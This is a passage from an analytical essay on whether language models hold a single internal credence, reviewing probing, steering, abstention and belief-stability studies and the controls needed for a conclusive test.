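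A probe on an early layer may therefore agree with the model's behaviour only because both depend on the topic. Deeper in the model, the best layer's probe did better than the word counts in all 11 tests, although choosing the best of 21 layers somewhat overstates the probe's performance. A realist should look for the credence in those later layers.

### Two measures that predict abstention

A credence should guide choices as well as reports, so it is also useful to examine when a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers first recorded the model's answer probability and rescaled it to match accuracy on separate questions. In another prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer on a scale of ten labels. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as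 a fifth option.

The table shows how closely the two measures were related and how well they predicted abstention. Pseudo-R-squared is a counterpart of R-squared for yes-or-no outcomes. All the predictions also use the question's difficulty, its topic and how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia.

| Model | Correlation of the two measures | Pseudo-R², answer probability | Pseudo-R², stated confidence | Pseudo-R², both |
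|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence and answer probability each improved the prediction of abstention in every model, even when the other was already included. They were about equally useful for this, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75).

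The researchers conclude that abstention depends on more than the strength of evidence in the answer probabilities. However, a single internal state could also produce this result. If both measures were noisy readings of one credence, and that credence drove abstention, the two together would still predict abstention better than either alone.

In another experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. If answer probability had the same value as the credence behind the decision, a model at 80% should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. For GPT-4o, the fitted switching point, in percent, was

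threshold = 1.80 × answer probability − 97.6

At an answer probability of 80%, this gives about 46%. GPT-4o was therefore as likely to abstain as to answer even when its measured confidence was far above the threshold. The multiplier was 0.66 for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen. Every model abstained more when its answer probability was lower, but the values did not match. Either answer probability is on a different scale from the credence, or the models did not apply the threshold as instructed.

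How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. When the threshold was 100%, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time under 13 of them, and the researchers chose one under which it always abstained. The instruction came before the question, so the paraphrase could have changed the model's confidence, its readout or its willingness to abstain.

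### One activation that predicts both measures

The researchers tested whether stated confidence and answer probability have a common source by fitting linear probes to Gemma's activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model replied. At layer 37, the probes predicted stated confidence with an R-squared of 0.39 and answer probability with an R-squared of 0.58.

| Quantity predicted | R² from activations | Gained by adding activations to the other measure | Gained by adding the other measure to activations |
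|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| Answer probability | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

The paper calls both measures "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". But an activation could produce these figures without containing a credence. Suppose it contains two unrelated quantities, u and v, and the model computes its answer probability from u and its stated confidence from v. The activation would then predict both measures, and neither measure would add information beyond what the activation contains.

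Predicting answer probability from the last layer's activation at this token is almost guaranteed to succeed, because the model computes the probabilities of the possible replies from that activation. R-squared rose to 0.74 at that layer, presumably staying below 1 because the relation is not linear. For stated confidence, R-squared peaked around layers 37 to 40 and then declined.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether the activation contributes only one number. If it did, and everything else in the two measures were unrelated noise, each R-squared would be the square of that measure's loading. The two measures should then correlate at

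√(0.39 × 0.58) ≈ 0.48

Gemma's correlation was 0.37. If a single internal number lies behind both measures, the probes probably recover it imperfectly, which would make the loadings higher than these figures suggest and the mismatch larger. So the activation seems to contain something that predicts one measure but not the other. The evidence is modest, because the difference is not large and the correlation comes from 1,000 questions while the probes used 1,999.

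This fits the researchers' proposal that the representation has several dimensions, with one component tied to generating the answer and another to evaluating it. An instrumentalist can accept that proposal, but a realist can reply that the extra information is not about confidence. For example, a preference for option 2 over option 3 would affect the answer probability and be present in the activation, but would not be part of a credence.

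These two measures also miss some of the information that predicts abstention. The same activations, recorded before the model could abstain, still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers removed what both measures could predict. Controlling for difficulty and topic reduced this only to 0.75. A probe for correctness added nothing (0.51). The researchers do not know what the remaining information is.

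### Steering the decision to abstain

An internal confidence signal could predict when the model abstains even if the model doesn't use it to decide, so the researchers also steered Gemma. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly: 25 on which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They then added or subtracted the average difference in activations between the two groups at the last token of the prompt on 500 other questions.

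Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if it had become less selective.

A *mediation analysis* estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The researchers estimated that 67.1% of steering's effect passed through the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. They estimated that 26.2% passed through the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence, not the rule for acting on it.

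But the main variable includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A variable that tracks the gap in probability between abstaining and the answers will account for much of the effect almost by definition.

The steering direction came from the same gap, so it may represent a tendency to answer instead of abstaining, which is different from a credence in a particular answer. One way to separate the two is to find the direction in prompts that do not mention abstention, then test it on decisions to abstain.

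### Signals before and after the answer

In the abstention study, researchers found a usable signal at the colon before the answer. In a separate study with several of the same researchers, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering at the colon did not affect stated confidence, but steering at the token after the answer did. The experiments differed in what the model had read and in what the researchers measured, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

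The abstention study used multiple-choice questions, so the model had read every possible answer when it reached the colon. The other study's main experiments used open trivia questions, where no candidate answer had yet appeared. In the abstention study, activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither stated confidence nor answer probability, so the signal seems to arise when the model processes the options.

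The outputs also differed in when the model produces them. The model chooses whether to abstain in the first token after the colon, so steering at the colon acts directly on that choice. The model states its confidence later, after processing its chosen answer, and can evaluate that answer afresh at the post-answer token. The abstention study found that activations at the colon predicted stated confidence, but this does not show that changing those activations would change the stated confidence.

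Both results could be right. A realist could say that the credence forms as soon as the model has an answer to assess, which is before the reply in multiple-choice questions and after it in open ones. Researchers could test this by steering the model's activations at the colon in a multiple-choice question, keeping the chosen answer fixed, and then asking for stated confidence. If the stated confidence did not change, the signal before the answer would probably be involved in choosing the answer, while a separate state determined the stated confidence.

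### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar compare an internal reading of accuracy with an internal reading of stated confidence. Their models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the main analysis uses the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not had chat training. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. In another, they asked it to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

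Linear probes predicted how often the model would solve a problem (R-squared up to 0.55) and its stated confidence (R-squared up to 0.85). The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings, because they can read different coordinates of an activation that rise and fall together. The direct test is to correlate the two probes' readings across the same questions.

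Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, in case single directions missed some overlap. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. This rules out a large overlap, but the angles don't account for correlations between coordinates. The two probes also came from different prompts, and Poulis and colleagues found that adding a request can by itself turn a truth direction almost perpendicular to the original.

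A second comparison replaced the probe weights with two directions, the difference in average activations between high and low stated confidence and the same difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity was negative and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

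They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing confidence. But the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem or the prompt's different layout may have.

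The reversal could occur without any change in how the model encodes confidence, because a difference between averages depends on which problems fall into each group. If, under the combined prompt, the model gave higher confidence to problems it usually got wrong, the two directions would tend to be opposed. For the realist, the result is mainly a warning that an internal reading can match stated confidence under one prompt and oppose it under another.

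Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer stated confidence on each problem. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The method is useful for calibration, but it isn't evidence of a shared state, because the researchers chose the steering strength to make stated confidence match the probe.

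### Commitment and correctness

In a June 2026 report, Kumaran compared a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right and whether it would later stand by that answer. The model answered a question and rated its confidence in response to a separate prompt. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. The confidence prompt did not mention this later choice.

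Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, including models that reason at length. For answer probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, but confident answers will still sometimes be wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder of the label ratings still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC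 for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

The result fits Kumaran's view of stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer. But a realist would also expect this result if the model had an inaccurate credence, since a model that is wrongly sure of an answer should stand by it. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even when it is poorly calibrated. The residual test counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a noisy copy of the evidence in answer probability, but a credence could also differ from answer probability.

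A model's confidence label or number and its later choice have something in common beyond accuracy, which gives some support for a shared state. But the common factor could be a general tendency towards caution on some topics, which would lower confidence and increase abstention without being a credence in any particular answer.

Kumaran also fitted probes to Gemma 4 31B at the post-answer token, before the prompt mentioned abstention. A probe for whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, a probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.66, and their weights were almost perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for abstention was only 0.68. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared once the model had processed its answer.

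The decision probe's readings formed two clusters that closely matched the answers the model later kept and withheld. This looks more like a binary state than a graded credence, but the probe was trained to separate these two groups, which encourages clustering. The centres of the clusters were 3.06 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.98 if both clusters were bell-shaped and equally wide. The probe's AUROC on held-out questions was lower, at 0.94, so fitting may have exaggerated the gap. A probe that predicts stated confidence at several levels would better test whether the state is graded.

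Kumaran then derived one steering direction from stated confidence and another from answer probability. In Gemma 3, the two were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to decode. In Gemma 4, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48 across the layers he steered. He then removed from each Gemma 4 direction the part it shared with the other, and steering with either remainder changed how often the model abstained. The directions came from prompts with no option to abstain, so this experiment avoids the main objection to the steering in the abstention study.

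Two perpendicular directions can both affect a decision without representing two states. For example, if later layers add the first and second coordinates of an activation to get a single credence, raising either coordinate raises that credence.

If both directions act through one credence, small changes along either should shift stated confidence and abstention in the same ratio. Suppose steering along the first direction raises stated confidence by 0.10 and reduces abstention by 20 percentage points. Steering along the second just enough to reduce abstention by 10 points should then raise stated confidence by about 0.05. If stated confidence did not change, the decision to abstain would depend on something that does not affect stated confidence.

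## What a failed test would show

If a confidence probe fails on reworded questions, a realist can blame the probe, while an instrumentalist can say there was no single state to find. The failure is informative only if the experiment would have detected a shared state had one existed, and even then it may rule out less than it seems to.

### Four ways to fail

The table assumes that the experiment's controls succeeded.

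| Outcome | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A probe fitted on wording A fails on wording B, but a new probe works | One linear code that the same probe can read under both wordings | One credence with a different code under each wording; separate credences |
| A probe transfers, but changing activations along its direction doesn't change the reports | That direction, at that layer and token, drives the reports | A credence elsewhere or in several copies; information the model does not use; no single state |
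| Changing a state shifts the reports under A but not under B | That state is a common mediator for A and B | A separate credence for B; an earlier state that feeds both; a readout under B that ignores the credence |
| One state shifts the reports under every wording but often disagrees with them | The reports are accurate readings of that state | A credence with a distorted readout; a credence plus other causes; a shared state that is not a credence |

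A probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence against a single credence, as the nearly perpendicular probes under changed instructions illustrate. The evidence is stronger if new probes fail too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

Information can also be easy to decode without having any measurable effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and searched their activations for directions that encoded which option the expert had named. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the fitted directions predicted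 how activations changed with the named option, with an R-squared of 0.94 on new questions. But removing them had no measurable effect on how the model began its explanation (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.003, where 1 is the effect of naming a different option).

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use is "not established". The explanation could depend on another direction, a non-linear code or another part of the model. The experiment also tested only the layer where the named option was easiest to decode.

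If an intervention works under wording A but not wording B, researchers should check whether anything can shift the reports under B. A model that answers "95" to every question under B would keep doing so even if its credence changed. If a same-wording swap shifts the reports under B but a swap from A does not, the model probably uses different states for the two wordings or encodes the same state differently. If neither swap shifts the reports, the experiment is uninformative about B.

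When a shared state doesn't match the reports, a distorted readout can explain the gap only if it follows the same rule on every question. Otherwise, something else must also affect the reports. Both sides could then be partly right, because the state would be a real cause of the reports, but an average of past reports might still predict the next one better than the state does.

### Failures of the instrument

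An experiment can miss an internal state because researchers look at the wrong layer or token, assume the state is encoded linearly, or use too few questions. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, describes a probe that failed in this way. The prompts described two routes, each a chain of named states, and Gemma 4 31B chose one. Sion tested whether the activation just before the model's answer contained a particular named state from the route it did not choose.

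On 293 pairs of prompts, the probe identified the right state in both prompts only 2% of the time. A simple method based on features of the text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen route, which was printed in the prompt. Its failure was therefore not evidence about the unchosen route.

In a redesigned experiment, the probe had to pick which of two continuations of the unchosen route led to a reward. It was right 47.9% of the time, about chance. Sion had also included a *positive control*, a task that a working probe should be able to do, which was to pick the first state on the chosen route from 12 candidates. The probe was right 39.9% of the time, far below the required 80%, so Sion called the main result inconclusive.

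The control score rose to 88.6% with more data and with the layer chosen by performance on the control task. Accuracy on the unchosen route was still only 52.1%, not significantly above chance. This result applies only to that probe and that prompt arrangement. When the rules that distinguished the two continuations came before the candidate names, accuracy was 70.3%, possibly because the activations for the names could then reflect those rules.

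When testing confidence, researchers could fit a probe to a property that rewording should not change, such as whether the answer is a person or a place, and check that the probe transfers from one wording to the other. They could also add an artificial signal of known size to the activations under both wordings and see whether their procedure recovers it.

A probe that looks for a non-linear code also needs a comparison with shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends using such control tasks and checking that the findings hold across random seeds and data splits.

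Positive controls can go wrong. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the control removed a direction chosen for its effect on the model's score for a particular word. A working test should have detected the removal. At layer 8, the test detected it every time in a model with 160 million parameters, but only 7% of the time in one with 410 million. But in the larger model, removing the direction usually harmed predictions of other words more than predictions of the chosen word. The control had not produced its intended effect, so the low detection rate was not good evidence that the test was insensitive.

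### Power and equivalence margins

An experiment may pass its positive control and still be too small to detect the effect it is looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of sound and emotion, found no effect in individual participants' physiological recordings, although its controls had passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

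An experiment's *minimum detectable effect* is usually the smallest true effect it would detect 80% of the time. With the usual 5% significance threshold, this is about 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose a same-wording swap raises reported confidence by 0.20, and the estimate for a cross-wording swap has a standard error of 0.05. The minimum detectable effect is then 0.14, so the experiment could easily miss a transfer ratio of 0.5, which is an effect of 0.10. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail, the control experiments found differences of less than 3 percentage points. But they could reliably detect only differences of about 17 to 23 points or more, so the paper does not treat these results as evidence of equivalence.

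To claim that an effect is absent, researchers need an *equivalence margin*, a range of effects too small to matter. The whole confidence interval has to fall inside it. Eftekharizadeh used a margin of ±0.10 when checking that control directions had practically no effect. To show that a cross-wording effect was less than a tenth of the same-wording effect of 0.20, researchers would need a margin of ±0.02. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the standard error would have to be about 0.01, which takes roughly 25 times as many independent questions as a standard error of 0.05.

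Claims that two reports agree also need a margin based on how much reports vary without any rewording. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in response to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.097. Two independent reports with this spread would typically differ by √2 × 0.097, or about 0.14. A second prompt told the models that their answers would be scored by mean squared error. The typical difference between the two prompts was 0.12 overall and 0.22 for Llama. If each comparison used one report from each prompt, only Llama's difference was clearly larger than chance variation.

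### When confidence should change

A change in confidence is not a fault if the new wording adds evidence. For example, a question about "the 1847 novel *Jane Eyre*" gives the model a date that could help it recall the author. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in a model's stated belief or behaviour after text accumulates in the prompt. Under this definition, a reasonable response to new information also counts as a shift.

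A new wording can also change the proposition. "Sydney is Australia's largest city" might be about area or population, but "Sydney is Australia's most populous city" is only about population. A model that is unsure what "largest" means here may reasonably have different confidence in the two sentences.

Names are a harder case. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models could recall the same fact when a question used another name for its subject. They used 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names from Wikipedia. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Conversely, it got José García Castro's sport wrong but answered correctly when the question used his less standard name, Pepillo II.

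Models were most consistent when names differed only by small changes in spelling, punctuation or accents. They were less consistent with aliases and abbreviations, especially initialisms. Accuracy was associated with how often the particular name appeared in the training data and with how often the person or thing appeared under any name. Nishida and colleagues conclude that recall depends partly but not entirely on the name used. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for a fact indirectly through context also lowered recall, while the choice of name had mixed effects.

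A model that doesn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta can reasonably be confident in a claim that uses one name and unsure of the same claim with the other. Researchers could ask the model whether the names belong to the same person, then repeat the confidence test with that fact in the prompt. If the difference in confidence disappears, the model was probably missing the connection. A difference that remains even though the model accepts that they are the same person is better evidence against a single credence.

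### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two states can also produce the same report now but react differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a belief's *content*, the prediction the model makes now, from its *weight*, the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Suppose a model predicts success with a probability of 0.7 under two wordings, but the prediction has a weight of 10 under one and 100 under the other. After ten failures, simple averaging gives

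(10 × 0.7 + 0) / (10 + 10) = 0.35 and (100 × 0.7 + 0) / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.64

In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of past results carried as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it described 8 results or 64. The paper counts two states as the same belief only if they agree in every readout, both now and after the same new evidence. A realist could accept one credence with a separate weight, but comparing only current reports would not reveal a difference in weight.

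*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how steadily 21 models accept true statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Before each true statement, the researchers placed 100 statements that were either fictional, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, or newly invented, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates. They then asked the models whether the true statement was true, false or neither.

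Their *retraction rate* is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the added text but not with it. The table gives the median across models for two of the three subjects.

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |
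| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar additions were therefore more disruptive than familiar ones. The main comparison varies the familiarity of the added statements, so it doesn't test whether familiar facts are themselves more stable. In an exploratory analysis, however, rare or obscure concepts recurred among the retracted facts in 15 of the 21 models. The added text could also lead a model to treat the question as one about an invented world, which would change the proposition being tested.

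Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which they relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe without changing the activations. Retraction rates stayed below 0.08, but because the activations were unchanged, these rates don't show that the models' internal states held steady while their answers changed. To test that, the researchers would need to apply the original probe to the true statements after the 100 added ones.

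Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured the stability of individual beliefs. For a statement P that the model believes, they calculated

stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x is any other statement in the set that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is a threshold for belief. If Pr(P | x) is above t for 176 of 200 such statements, the stability of P is 0.88. The researchers estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P."

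Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments. A statement's probability alone only partly predicted its stability, with a median R-squared of 0.39 to 0.47 depending on the subject. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their probability in different models, although the correlations were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31.

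The researchers then paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability and had a simulated user challenge the model's judgement three times. The model's judgement of the less stable statement shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 12 combinations, and 11 of those differences were in the expected direction.

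If this result holds up, two propositions with equal credence can respond differently to the same pressure, so a realist should not expect a rewording that adds evidence to shift them equally. The experiment used challenges instead of paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether less stable beliefs are also more sensitive to wording alone. Greater stability isn't always better, because a false belief that survives every correction is also stable.

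### Rivals to a single credence

If the controls succeed but the tests still fail, several views could replace the idea of a single credence, and they lead to different predictions about what is inside the model.

| View | What the model contains | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | A lower and an upper bound for each proposition | Two internal quantities affect reports under every wording, and reports vary more when the bounds are further apart |
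| Fragmentation | A separate credence for each kind of context | Swaps work within a context but not between contexts |
| Indeterminacy | A state that fixes comparisons but no exact number | Equally good ways of decoding the state agree on the ranking but not on the values |
| Pattern in behaviour | No state that matches the summary | A summary predicts new reports, but no single intervention shifts them all |

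On the *imprecise* view, a model might be between 0.4 and 0.8 confident in one answer and exactly 0.6 confident in another. Suppose it reports a value a quarter of the way up each range under one wording, and three quarters of the way up under another. The first answer gets 0.5 and then 0.7, while the second gets 0.6 both times, so the two wordings rank the answers in opposite orders. In the measurement model with one credence and positive loadings, only error can reverse the ranking. To explain the titanium case, the imprecise view would need a range from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with a model that gave the same answer every time.

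*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds such ranges by training several small add-ons for one model and using their predictions to set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each answer. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution within those bounds favours another. The ranges come from differences between the add-ons, so they aren't evidence that an ordinary model contains two bounds.

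*Fragmentation* would explain why a state affects confidence in one setting but not another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense, without having a single belief-like representation. Different answers in different contexts do not by themselves show fragmentation. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studies prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. The model answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about reality, yet changing one shared internal representation affects both kinds of answer. A separate mechanism at the question determines which value the model retrieves. A model could likewise express different confidence in two contexts while using one shared representation.

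A test may also fail because the model's credence differs from run to run, even if each run has only one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), models reasoned about uncertain situations, such as whether a player in a game was the werewolf. Their probabilities were more similar across runs that shared the same written reasoning than across runs that reasoned differently about the same situation. Tests for a single credence in models that reason at length should therefore keep the reasoning fixed.

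*Indeterminacy* differs from imprecision because even the bounds have no exact values. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad reported results that could fit this view. Their two methods of estimating conditional probability gave positively correlated stability rankings in every setting but very different absolute scores. They caution that their probes do not directly observe "a uniquely defined latent credence distribution". But the methods differed in how they treated statements that were neither true nor false, which could explain the different scores. Stronger evidence would come from several decoding methods that passed the same causal tests equally well and still disagreed on the values.

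If confidence is only a *pattern in behaviour*, many small causes like Thomson's could produce it. Finding such a pattern would not rule out the other views, since they all allow patterns in behaviour too.

### Different answers for different questions

Different views may be right for different questions. A model might have a single credence about the location of Paris, separate credences about David Guetta and Jack Back, and no definite credence about whether a violin is a string. The violin example comes from the borderline statements that models often stopped accepting in the study by Dies, Maynard and colleagues. Mahaut and colleagues' probe scores are also consistent with this possibility, since they were steady across paraphrases for many facts but erratic for some.

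An average transfer ratio of 0.5 could mean that swaps have half their full effect on every question, or that they have their full effect on half the questions and none on the rest. Researchers could distinguish these cases by repeating the swap many times for each receiving question, using different donor questions.

Researchers should also choose the groups in advance, for example by how common the names in the question are. If they select the questions on which a swap happened to work and then report that swaps work on those questions, success is partly guaranteed. They can avoid this by using some donor questions to sort the receiving questions into groups and other donor questions to test the result.

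### How each side can reply

If the test fails, a realist's strongest reply is that the credence is real but its location varies in a regular way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that probes for truth work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex. A model might evaluate two simple claims first and combine them later. Researchers with a rule for which layer to probe for each type of sentence could then find a uniform system that a probe at one layer would miss.

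This reply is testable if the rule predicts where the credence will be in new sentences, but it becomes unfalsifiable if the realist proposes a new layer, code or distortion after every failure, especially given Sutter and colleagues' proof about arbitrarily complex maps. Eftekharizadeh's safeguard is to revise methods freely during development but not replace them after the final test, because researchers might otherwise keep searching until one method succeeds.

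If two wordings produce different credences, realists can also say that the model understood them as two different propositions. This is reasonable when the model denies that Jack Back is David Guetta. But if the only evidence for two propositions is the difference in confidence, no result could count against realism.

An instrumentalist can reply that the failure was to be expected, because a summary of the model's behavior can be useful whether or not an internal state lies behind it. Interpretationism in philosophy supports this reply, since interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if and only if an observer can suitably interpret it as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of this view might imply that even thermometers have beliefs, which is one reason to add further conditions.

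The instrumentalist also needs to say what would count as failure. Any list of reports has an average, so if calculating it were enough to assign a credence, no result could count against the view. The single number should therefore predict reports under new wordings better than the question's difficulty alone, and about as well as a summary with a separate number for each context. In the titanium case, 0.5 is the correct average but differs from every report by 0.5. If such cases were common and two numbers predicted the reports much better than one, the single credence would have failed even as a summary.
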